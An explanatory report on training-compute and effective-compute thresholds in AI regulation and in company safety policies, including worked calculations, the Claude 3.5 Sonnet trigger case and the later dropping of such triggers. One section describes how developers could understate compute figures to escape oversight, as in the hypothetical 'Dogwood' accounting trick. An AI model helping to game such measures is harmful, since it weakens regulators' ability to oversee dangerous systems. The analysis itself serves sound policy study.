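# Manipulating effective compute and other measures used to trigger AI regulation

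## What is training compute, and why do rules use it?

Several laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models above a certain size, usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California sets one at 10^26. A developer whose model stays below a threshold avoids the duties attached to it, so it has a reason to keep the figure low. Whether it can do so without building a weaker model depends on what the rule measures. Besides training compute, researchers and regulators have considered scores on standard tests, a model's average error in predicting text, and "effective compute", a hybrid that converts a performance score into an amount of computation.

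### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first large training run, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. Post-training follows, and can include fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers that are scored and is adjusted to make the better ones more likely.

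A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Physical training compute is the total number of these operations performed in training. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total; the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts speed to a total for the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip. The chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

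Nobody has to watch the chips to get a fair estimate, though. For an ordinary language model the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four more. For a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion), the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 405B is almost this size, and the German trade article *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training at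 about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the A100's top speed, 3.6 × 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 19 weeks, and real training runs fall well short of top speed.

The rule of thumb leaves out some of the arithmetic that long texts require. For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, it should count only the parameters in use. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, since the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. Which stages of training to include matters more. They would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But that figure dates from 2024, before large reinforcement-learning runs became common, and they also estimate that post-training techniques can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. The EU and California both count post-training.

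### From compute to capability

Pretraining directly lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A model that is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.08.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to compute. A common form is loss = E + A/C^α, where C is compute, A and α are constants estimated from the runs, and E is a floor that more compute cannot lower. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. This regularity is the main reason people think they can learn something about a model from a count of operations before anyone has tested it.

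Legislators care about what a model can do, however, and loss measures that only indirectly. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures it more directly. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmark scores also tend to improve with compute, but less smoothly than loss does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

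### Why regulators settled on a crude proxy

Rules use training compute mostly because developers can calculate it before training starts. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, if only to budget for the chips, so it can know whether a rule will apply. A regulator can therefore impose requirements on the training run itself, such as protecting the model from theft, which it could not do using test scores because they are only available after training.

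Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. Companies that rent out chips know how much computing a customer has used, even without seeing the model's design or training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, warns that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to "widespread null compliance". It cites New York's earlier experience with AI policy.

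Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, not counting staff or experiments. A threshold in that range therefore spares university groups and most small firms. Finally, they argue that compute is hard to game by using less of it, because with a given training method, less compute produces a weaker and presumably less dangerous model.

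Compute is still not a good basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs, and its defenders propose it only as a first filter. Regulators would use this cheap measurement to pick out the few models that deserve attention, then use slower, more expensive evaluations to decide what the developer must do about them. Heim and Koessler compare this to the way the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic about compute in general but similarly conclude that rules should not rely on it alone and that it may work best as an initial screen.

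The argument is persuasive for models that the filter catches by mistake, because the later evaluation can clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because a pure compute rule doesn't require anyone to examine them again. A crude filter can therefore still be useful, but only if it is hard to evade.

### The main defect, and a proposed repair

As architectures, data and learning algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP yields more capability, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that older estimate held, three years would bring four doublings, and performance that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take only about 6 × 10^23 in late 2026, far below the EU's threshold.

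Meanwhile, developers have kept spending more, which creates the opposite problem. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold can therefore be too low, covering many models that are no longer remarkable, and also too high, missing efficient ones, so raising or lowering it fixes one problem but worsens the other.

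The proposed solution is effective compute, which is the compute that a fixed older training method would have needed to match a model's performance on a stated test. If the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model above was trained with a method four times as efficient as the old one on that test, its effective compute would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the measured condition that makes a duty apply. Any of the three kinds of trigger described here can use physical compute, effective compute or a test score.

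The simplest rule sets a fixed threshold, as the EU's AI Act does. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is still presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That presumption classifies the model as having "systemic risk", so its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission may change the threshold, and may also designate a model below it as having systemic risk on other grounds.

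California's threshold comes from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 3.6 × 10^25 model would be over the European threshold but under the Californian one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update these definitions. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, criteria similar to the reasons given above for using compute. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act uses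 the same 10^26 figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A rule can instead require a new assessment when compute has increased by a set factor since the last one. If that factor is four, a developer that last assessed a model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would have to assess again at 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. The trigger rises as the developer progresses, so nobody has to specify the dangerous level in advance. However, it depends on measurements of both the new model and the last-assessed model, and an error in either moves the trigger.

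A growth cap limits how far or how fast the measure may rise, for example to no more than ten times the previous year's figure. A developer that reaches a cap must stop or at least wait, whereas passing a threshold brings tests and paperwork. Developers therefore gain more from understating the measure under a cap than under any other rule that uses it.

### Why a costly proxy invites manipulation

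In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. A regulator cares about something hard to measure, here dangerous capability, and picks a proxy that moved with it in the past, when nobody had a reason to lower the proxy on its own. Once a high value of the proxy costs money, companies look for the cheapest way to lower it, which may leave the capability unchanged.

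The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A covered company that meets its duties pays no fine, but the fines make ignoring those duties expensive and so make it more attractive not to be covered at all.

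How much damage this does depends on how closely the proxy is tied to the capability. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer cannot simply use less compute and keep the same capabilities, but it might well lower its score on a particular benchmark without losing much elsewhere.

A low compute figure is not always the result of manipulation. Suppose four developers each report 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. Alder found a better training method and needed only that much compute to train a very capable model. Birch restarted its training run after a hardware fault, and its engineers accidentally left out the operations from before the restart. Cedar trained a smaller, weaker model to avoid regulation. Dogwood used well over the threshold to train its model and arranged its accounting so that some of the operations did not count.

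Only Dogwood manipulated the measure, meaning that it acted in order to change the figure and made the figure a worse guide to what the model can do. Cedar also acted because of the rule, but its model really is weaker, which the rule allows. Birch made a measurement error. Honest errors like this can make the figure too high or too low, while manipulation under a trigger like this one lowers it. Alder made an efficiency gain, which Heim and Koessler class as natural progress and not as circumvention. I think that holds even if the threshold prompted the research.

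Alder and Dogwood need different remedies, though they may look equally worrying to a regulator because each has a powerful model that escapes scrutiny. Alder's case needs a lower threshold or a measure that allows for efficiency, Birch's needs clearer counting rules and a margin of error, and Dogwood's needs inspection and penalties. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

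## How is effective compute calculated, and why does the benchmark matter?

Alder's model stayed under California's threshold because Alder had found a better way to train it. A count of physical operations doesn't reflect that improvement. Effective compute does, because it is the number of operations a fixed older method would have needed to produce a model that performs equally well. Calculating it requires testing the new model and comparing its results with those of older models whose training compute is known.

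### Reading the figure off a curve

Take some older models built by one method at different sizes, give them all the same test, and plot each one's result, s, against its training compute, C. A smooth line through the points is the reference curve:

s = f(C)

The curve gives the expected result for a given amount of compute. A new model's effective compute, E, is the amount of compute at which the expected result equals the model's actual result.

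E = f⁻¹(s_new)

The formula does not include the new model's own training compute. Dividing E by that compute gives how many times more compute the older method would have needed.

When the result is a loss, the curve is usually the scaling law from the previous section. With L₀ as the floor (E now stands for effective compute), the law and its inverse are:

L = L₀ + kC^(−b)

E = (k / (L_new − L₀))^(1/b)

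Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give constants for small language models of two designs. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design until about 2017, read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them and underlie nearly all of today's language models, can consult every earlier token directly. The floor is 1.9 for both. For modern transformers k is 86.2 and b is 0.093, so a transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP should reach a loss of about 1.9 + 2.80 = 4.70. For LSTMs k is 39.7 and b is 0.067. An LSTM would therefore reach the same loss at:

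E = (39.7 / 2.80)^(1/0.067) ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP

Measured against LSTMs, the transformer's effective compute is about 15 times its physical compute.

Benchmark scores need a different curve because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The usual choice works with the odds of a correct answer, s/(1 − s), and assumes that their logarithm rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + c log₁₀C

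log₁₀E = (ln(s_new/(1 − s_new)) − a) / c

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen earlier found that this form predicts benchmark scores from scale most accurately.

Suppose that older models trained with 10^24 FLOP get 20% of the questions right and those trained with 10^25 FLOP get 50%. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so each tenfold increase in compute quadruples them. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the previous section scores 83.3%, which is odds of 5:1. These odds are five times those of the 10^25 FLOP models, which corresponds to log 5/log 4 ≈ 1.16 tenfold increases in compute. The model's effective compute is 10^25 × 10^1.16 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times its physical compute.

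That answer depends on the shape of the curve as well as the scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different curve, in which −ln(s) falls as a power of compute. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used to fit it, with an average error of about two percentage points. A curve of this shape can also pass through 20% at 10^24 FLOP and 50% at 10^25, but it reaches 83.3% only at about 3.8 × 10^26. The same model's effective compute would then be almost eleven times its physical compute, instead of four times.

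More reference models would help to choose between the two shapes, at least in the range those models cover. But a frontier model will usually score above all of them, and nobody is likely to use 10^26 FLOP to train a model with an outdated method just to extend the curve. Public data are also scarce. For *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 AI systems and found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026. An outsider would therefore have to fit the curve mostly to open models.

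### How the measure developed

The idea began with a simpler comparison, made at a single level of performance instead of along a curve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute it took in later years to match the 2012 image classifier AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

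Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended this to language and to many levels of performance in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all measuring loss on the same few collections of text. They multiplied each model's parameters and training tokens by factors that grew exponentially with its publication date, and looked for the growth rates that made a single scaling law fit best. Effective compute is six times the product of the adjusted parameters and the adjusted tokens. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

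This version of effective compute describes the field as a whole. Two models with the same parameter count, number of training tokens and publication date get the same figure even if one is much better, so a regulator couldn't use it to judge a particular model. The main version also assumes that better methods multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried variants without that assumption, which predicted the data almost as well. Their analysis leaves out post-training.

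Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already studied that missing part in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated a "compute-equivalent gain" for each technique that developers apply after pretraining. If a model trained with compute C uses the technique, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to perform as well, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5 and some exceeded 20, though adapting the model to use them typically took less than 1% of its original training compute. They relied on results from other people's papers, which often allowed them to estimate only a lower bound on the gain.

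Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a version that works for individual models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They combined several benchmarks into one capability score and fitted a line relating that score to log compute within Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They then inverted the line, as above, to estimate how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model's score.

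### Why there is no single multiplier

The efficiency multiplier for transformers over LSTMs depends on the amount of training compute. In the loss example above, it was 15 for a transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP. A transformer trained with 10^17 FLOP reaches a loss of 4.16, which an LSTM would reach at about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, so the multiplier rises to 37.

The multiplier grows with compute because the transformer's loss has a larger exponent b and so falls faster. If both designs had the same b, their curves would be parallel on a logarithmic plot, and the horizontal distance between them, which represents the multiplier, would be constant. Setting the two losses equal shows that the multiplier grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer's loss may fall faster partly because LSTMs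 make poor use of long passages. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the beginning of a text but fell behind on later ones.

Gundlach and colleagues put the multiplier at 7.9 for a loss of 5.3 and at 29 for a loss of 4.4. They estimate 77 at the compute levels typical of 2017. At 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate 352, even for a transformer trained in the less efficient style of 2020. The last two figures are long extrapolations, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters. They estimate that all the improvements they considered between 2012 and 2023 give a combined factor of 3,360. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, that total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The evidence that the multiplier grows with compute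 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size at the frontier.

The same experiments also compared modern transformers with 2017-style ones, but here the two exponents were nearly equal (0.093 and 0.089). Measured against the 2017-style curve, the transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP has an effective compute of only 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. Its loss is still 4.70, but changing the older models used for comparison lowers the multiplier from 15 to 1.1.

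The choice of reference curve also affects rules based on growth in effective compute, unless the curves are parallel. If they are, the error inflates every model's figure equally and cancels when one figure is divided by another. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute without changing its modern transformer method. Its effective compute rises by a factor of about 4.3 against the 2017-style curve and 6.8 against the LSTM curve. Under a rule that requires a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the LSTM reference would trigger one after only a 2.7-fold increase in physical compute.

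Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains larger and larger sparse transformers over several years, always by the same method. The method's advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

The phrase "older method" also doesn't specify which data the method uses. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small experiments that combined model designs, from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo 2, with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement. A reference curve for "the 2019 method" could therefore differ greatly depending on whether it uses 2019's text or only 2019's model design. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains most of the measured gains. It warns that relaxing common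 assumptions could change some estimates of progress by nearly a factor of ten.

Similar published estimates are less reassuring than they look, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but two are for the compute needed to train a model and the other is for the cost of running a finished one.

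### How the benchmark changes the answer

Davidson and colleagues' results show how much effective compute can depend on the benchmark. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for training models on human examples and preferences, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Training on carefully cleaned scientific text, then taking the most common of many answers, gave a gain of more than 6 on two science benchmarks and more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. To give each model a single effective compute figure, someone would have to pick one of its gains or find a way to average them.

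The choice of benchmark should usually matter less for models that have only been through pretraining, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Across 77 such models, Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores on a range of benchmarks. Post-training and specialisation weaken this correlation between scores.

In an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. OpenAI probably made o1-high by giving GPT-4o reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The "high" setting lets the model work for longer. Epoch AI guesses that this extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not published the details. On GPQA Diamond,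 a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On Level 5 of the MATH benchmark, which contains its hardest problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%.

A figure based on loss would hardly change. Even if the extra training had been as productive as ordinary pretraining, 10% more compute would raise effective compute by only 10%. With an exponent of 0.093, the part of the loss above the floor would then fall by less than 1%. But reasoning training rewards correct answers rather than accurate prediction of ordinary text, so the loss might not fall at all.

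Benchmark scores can be converted into compute by assuming, as in the earlier example, that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four on both tests. The odds on GPQA Diamond rose by a factor of 3.6, which corresponds to about 8.5 times the compute. On MATH Level 5 they rose from 1:1 to 19:1, which corresponds to about 130 times. Real curves would have different slopes, which would also vary between the tests. The result also depends on whether the calculation corrects for guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Subtracting that chance score before calculating the odds raises the GPQA figure from 8.5 to 15.

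A third way to compare the two models uses many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one scale using results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4o has a capability score of 1.77 and o1-high has 2.28. How much compute that gap of 0.51 represents depends on how fast the score rises with compute, which the paper estimates separately for three families of Llama models. The gap represents 13 times as much compute at the rate for Llama 2, the fastest-rising family, and 70 times as much at the rate for Llama 3.1, the slowest.

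| Basis of comparison | GPT-4o | o1-high | Implied increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text | – | little or no improvement expected | at most about 1.1 times |
| GPQA Diamond, illustrative curve | 48% | 77% | 8.5 times (15 after correcting for guessing) |
| MATH Level 5, illustrative curve | 50% | 95% | 130 times |
| Combined scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.77 | 2.28 | 13 to 70 times |

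All these figures may be correct, because they measure different things, but a rule has to use one of them. If a rule required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a developer that had last assessed GPT-4o would have to assess o1-high under any of the benchmark figures. Under the loss figure, the developer could release o1-high without a new assessment.

Combining benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one test, but it also hides differences between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a regulator used only one of these benchmarks, such a model's effective compute would depend on which one the regulator chose. The combined scale would give a figure in between, which could understate the model's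 programming ability, and that might be the ability the regulator was worried about.

Some of o1-high's advantage comes from writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and an evaluator can allow more or less of this. Such choices are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, asking a model to think step by step had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, with no extra training. If the new model is tested with such help and the reference models were tested without it, the new model's effective compute includes the gain from the help. Giving both the same help is fairer but doesn't remove the problem, because larger models often benefit more. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed which prompting techniques to allow, or at what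 stage of a model's life to test it.

### Is the term too ambiguous to use?

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen argued that people often discuss effective compute without stating the benchmark, the scale or the date of the method they are comparing with. Larsen said AI companies' safety policies have the same gap. Without those details, a claim such as "this model has ten times the effective compute" has no definite meaning.

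Larsen supports the point about scale with a graph from Kaplan and colleagues in which the LSTM and transformer curves are not parallel. That graph plots loss against the number of parameters, not compute, so it doesn't quite establish the point. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues do, at least for small models.

Larsen also says that if LSTMs stopped improving with scale, switching to transformers might count as a millionfold increase in effective compute even if the real difference in ability was small. In the formula for loss, E grows without limit as L_new approaches the older method's floor, L₀, because the denominator approaches zero. Once the new model's loss is below that floor, no amount of compute would let the older method catch up, so effective compute is undefined. It is also undefined on a benchmark where a model gets every question right.

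Replacing either of them creates a break in the series. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit difference between systems on MMLU corresponded to a difference of about one unit on MMLU-Pro when scores were expressed as log-odds, but about 1.3 units when they were raw percentages. Growth measured across such a change would therefore depend partly on how the analyst chose to join the two tests.

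A reader of the post asked why rules shouldn't simply use physical FLOP. Larsen answered that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same FLOP can differ greatly in capability, and that thresholds should follow risk as closely as possible. This is also the original argument for effective compute. Larsen prefers to base rules on benchmark scores, for instance by requiring thorough tests after every five-point gain on a simple benchmark.

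A rule can remove this ambiguity by specifying how to calculate effective compute. For example, it could define effective compute as the training FLOP that a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model's score on a named version of GPQA Diamond, with a published curve, a fixed prompt and a fixed limit on answer length. Two competent evaluators should then get nearly the same figure, though people could still object that it is a poor guide to danger. Heim and Koessler see most promise in standardising the measure, perhaps with an agreed basket of benchmarks, and suggest that it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. In 2024 they considered it useful inside companies, which have the necessary data, but advised regulators not to use it yet.

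Once everything is specified, though, effective compute contains no more information about a model than the model's test result does. On the illustrative curve, a threshold of 1.4 × 10^26 effective FLOP is equivalent to a score of 83%. Ruan and colleagues predicted models' performance on difficult tasks much more accurately from a combined capability score than from physical FLOP, but the improvement came from the benchmarks, since converting the score into Llama 2 FLOP only changed the units.

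The conversion does help a regulator decide how to space assessments. On the same illustrative curve, a fourfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.3. Successive fourfold increases raise a model's score from 50% to about 70%, then 84%, then 92%. Larsen's rule of one assessment per five points would require four assessments during the first increase and only one during the last, even though matching either increase with the older method would take four times as much compute.

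## Who has used effective compute in a safety rule?

Three AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to repeat their safety tests, all in voluntary policies. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy in which a fourfold increase in effective compute triggered new tests. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By February 2026, all three companies had dropped these triggers.

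### What the companies specified

Anthropic gave the most detail. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy described effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train the model without later improvements in technique. Anthropic proposed to track it with a measure such as loss on a test set, but did not name the test set.

Later versions relied less on loss and more on performance on dangerous tasks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model could meet this condition through a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. This meant that the pretrained model had improved as much as if the developer had trained the baseline model with four times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure the increase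 during pretraining by testing the model on a weighted mix of datasets in subjects such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

Because the comparison was with the last-assessed model, small increases accumulated. Two successive 2.5-fold increases would give a 6.25-fold increase and trigger an assessment, though neither would alone. OpenAI did not define effective compute or say which earlier model its doubling was measured from. None of the three companies named the benchmark or published the reference curve, an omission that Larsen complained about.

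Anthropic's definition also left out post-training, because the company had no metric for it. A second condition required an assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. If Anthropic had given reasoning training to a model it had already assessed, as OpenAI probably did to make o1-high, the model's effective compute would not have risen, because the pretrained model would have been the same. A new assessment would have been required only if the six-month condition was met or the company's Responsible Scaling Officer chose to require one.

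The time limits mattered more than they might seem to. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these multiplied effective compute by about 12 a year, excluding gains from post-training. The table shows how long it would take to reach each trigger at that pace.

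| Company | Increase in effective compute | Time to reach it at 12 times a year | Separate time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3.4 months | none |
| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | 4 times | 6.7 months | 6 months of post-training progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 8.7 months | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

At an average pace of progress, then, the time limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually have triggered a new assessment before the effective-compute thresholds did. Those thresholds mainly guarded against unusually fast progress.

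Anthropic also used effective compute to restrict training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause the training of any other model that reached the same effective compute. When a model fell just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further growth in effective compute to less than the usual fourfold step. Under both rules, a low figure would have let training continue.

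### The case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic said the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, which had been through its full evaluation protocol, but had not reached the fourfold trigger. Its policy therefore did not require the full protocol for the new model, but Anthropic ran safety tests on it anyway.

Outsiders could not reproduce the calculation, because Anthropic had not published the two models' losses, their training compute or its reference curve. Published benchmark scores could not show whether the new model had passed the trigger either. Anthropic reported that the new model scored 59.4% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 50.4% for Opus, and 64% on an internal coding test, compared with 38%. If we again assume that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by four, the science scores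 imply that effective compute rose 1.8 times, well under the trigger, while the coding scores imply 5.9 times, well over it.

None of this suggests that Anthropic manipulated the figure. The policy then in force suggested using loss to measure effective compute, and post-training can greatly raise a coding score without changing loss much, so the company's statement may well have been correct. But nobody outside the company could tell whether the calculation was correct, mistaken or dishonest.

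Anthropic had trouble making predictions with effective compute. The first version of its policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Such omissions can make scores too low unintentionally, though Anthropic thought these ones posed little risk.

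### What replaced the triggers

Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold interval in February 2025. It said it would instead regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any that showed an exceptional increase in capabilities. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 applied to every frontier model it planned to release, and to other deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability. Neither company replaced its old multiplier with a new one.

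Anthropic had already lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six in October 2024. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. It kept the fourfold trigger until February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect. Under the new policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis.

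Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said that AI was developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. Neither reason is specific to effective compute, and Anthropic does not explain in the policy why it removed the fourfold trigger. The July 2026 version has no such trigger either.

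This change makes the reporting deadline easier to check, since anyone can see whether a report appeared within six months. But the policy states no calculation for judging whether a model is "significantly more capable", so outsiders have even less to test than they had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The speed of progress as a threshold

Anthropic had a second use for effective compute, which was to detect whether AI was speeding up AI research. If models do much of the work of improving their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than a company can prepare for them. Anthropic therefore set a threshold at two years' worth of average progress in one year. Its estimate of average progress included a factor of three a year for post-training, which it called informal:

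4.2 (compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35 times a year

Two years of such progress multiply effective compute by 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The threshold was therefore an observed or projected thousandfold increase in the effective compute of the world's most capable model over one year.

Squaring the estimate magnifies any error in it. The factor of 2.8 comes from the eight-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. If the other two factors were exactly right, the confidence interval on the halving time would put the threshold anywhere from about 500 to 4,400 times.

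Version 3.0 removed the thousandfold figure and referred only to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of that progress, since experiments also need chips and time.

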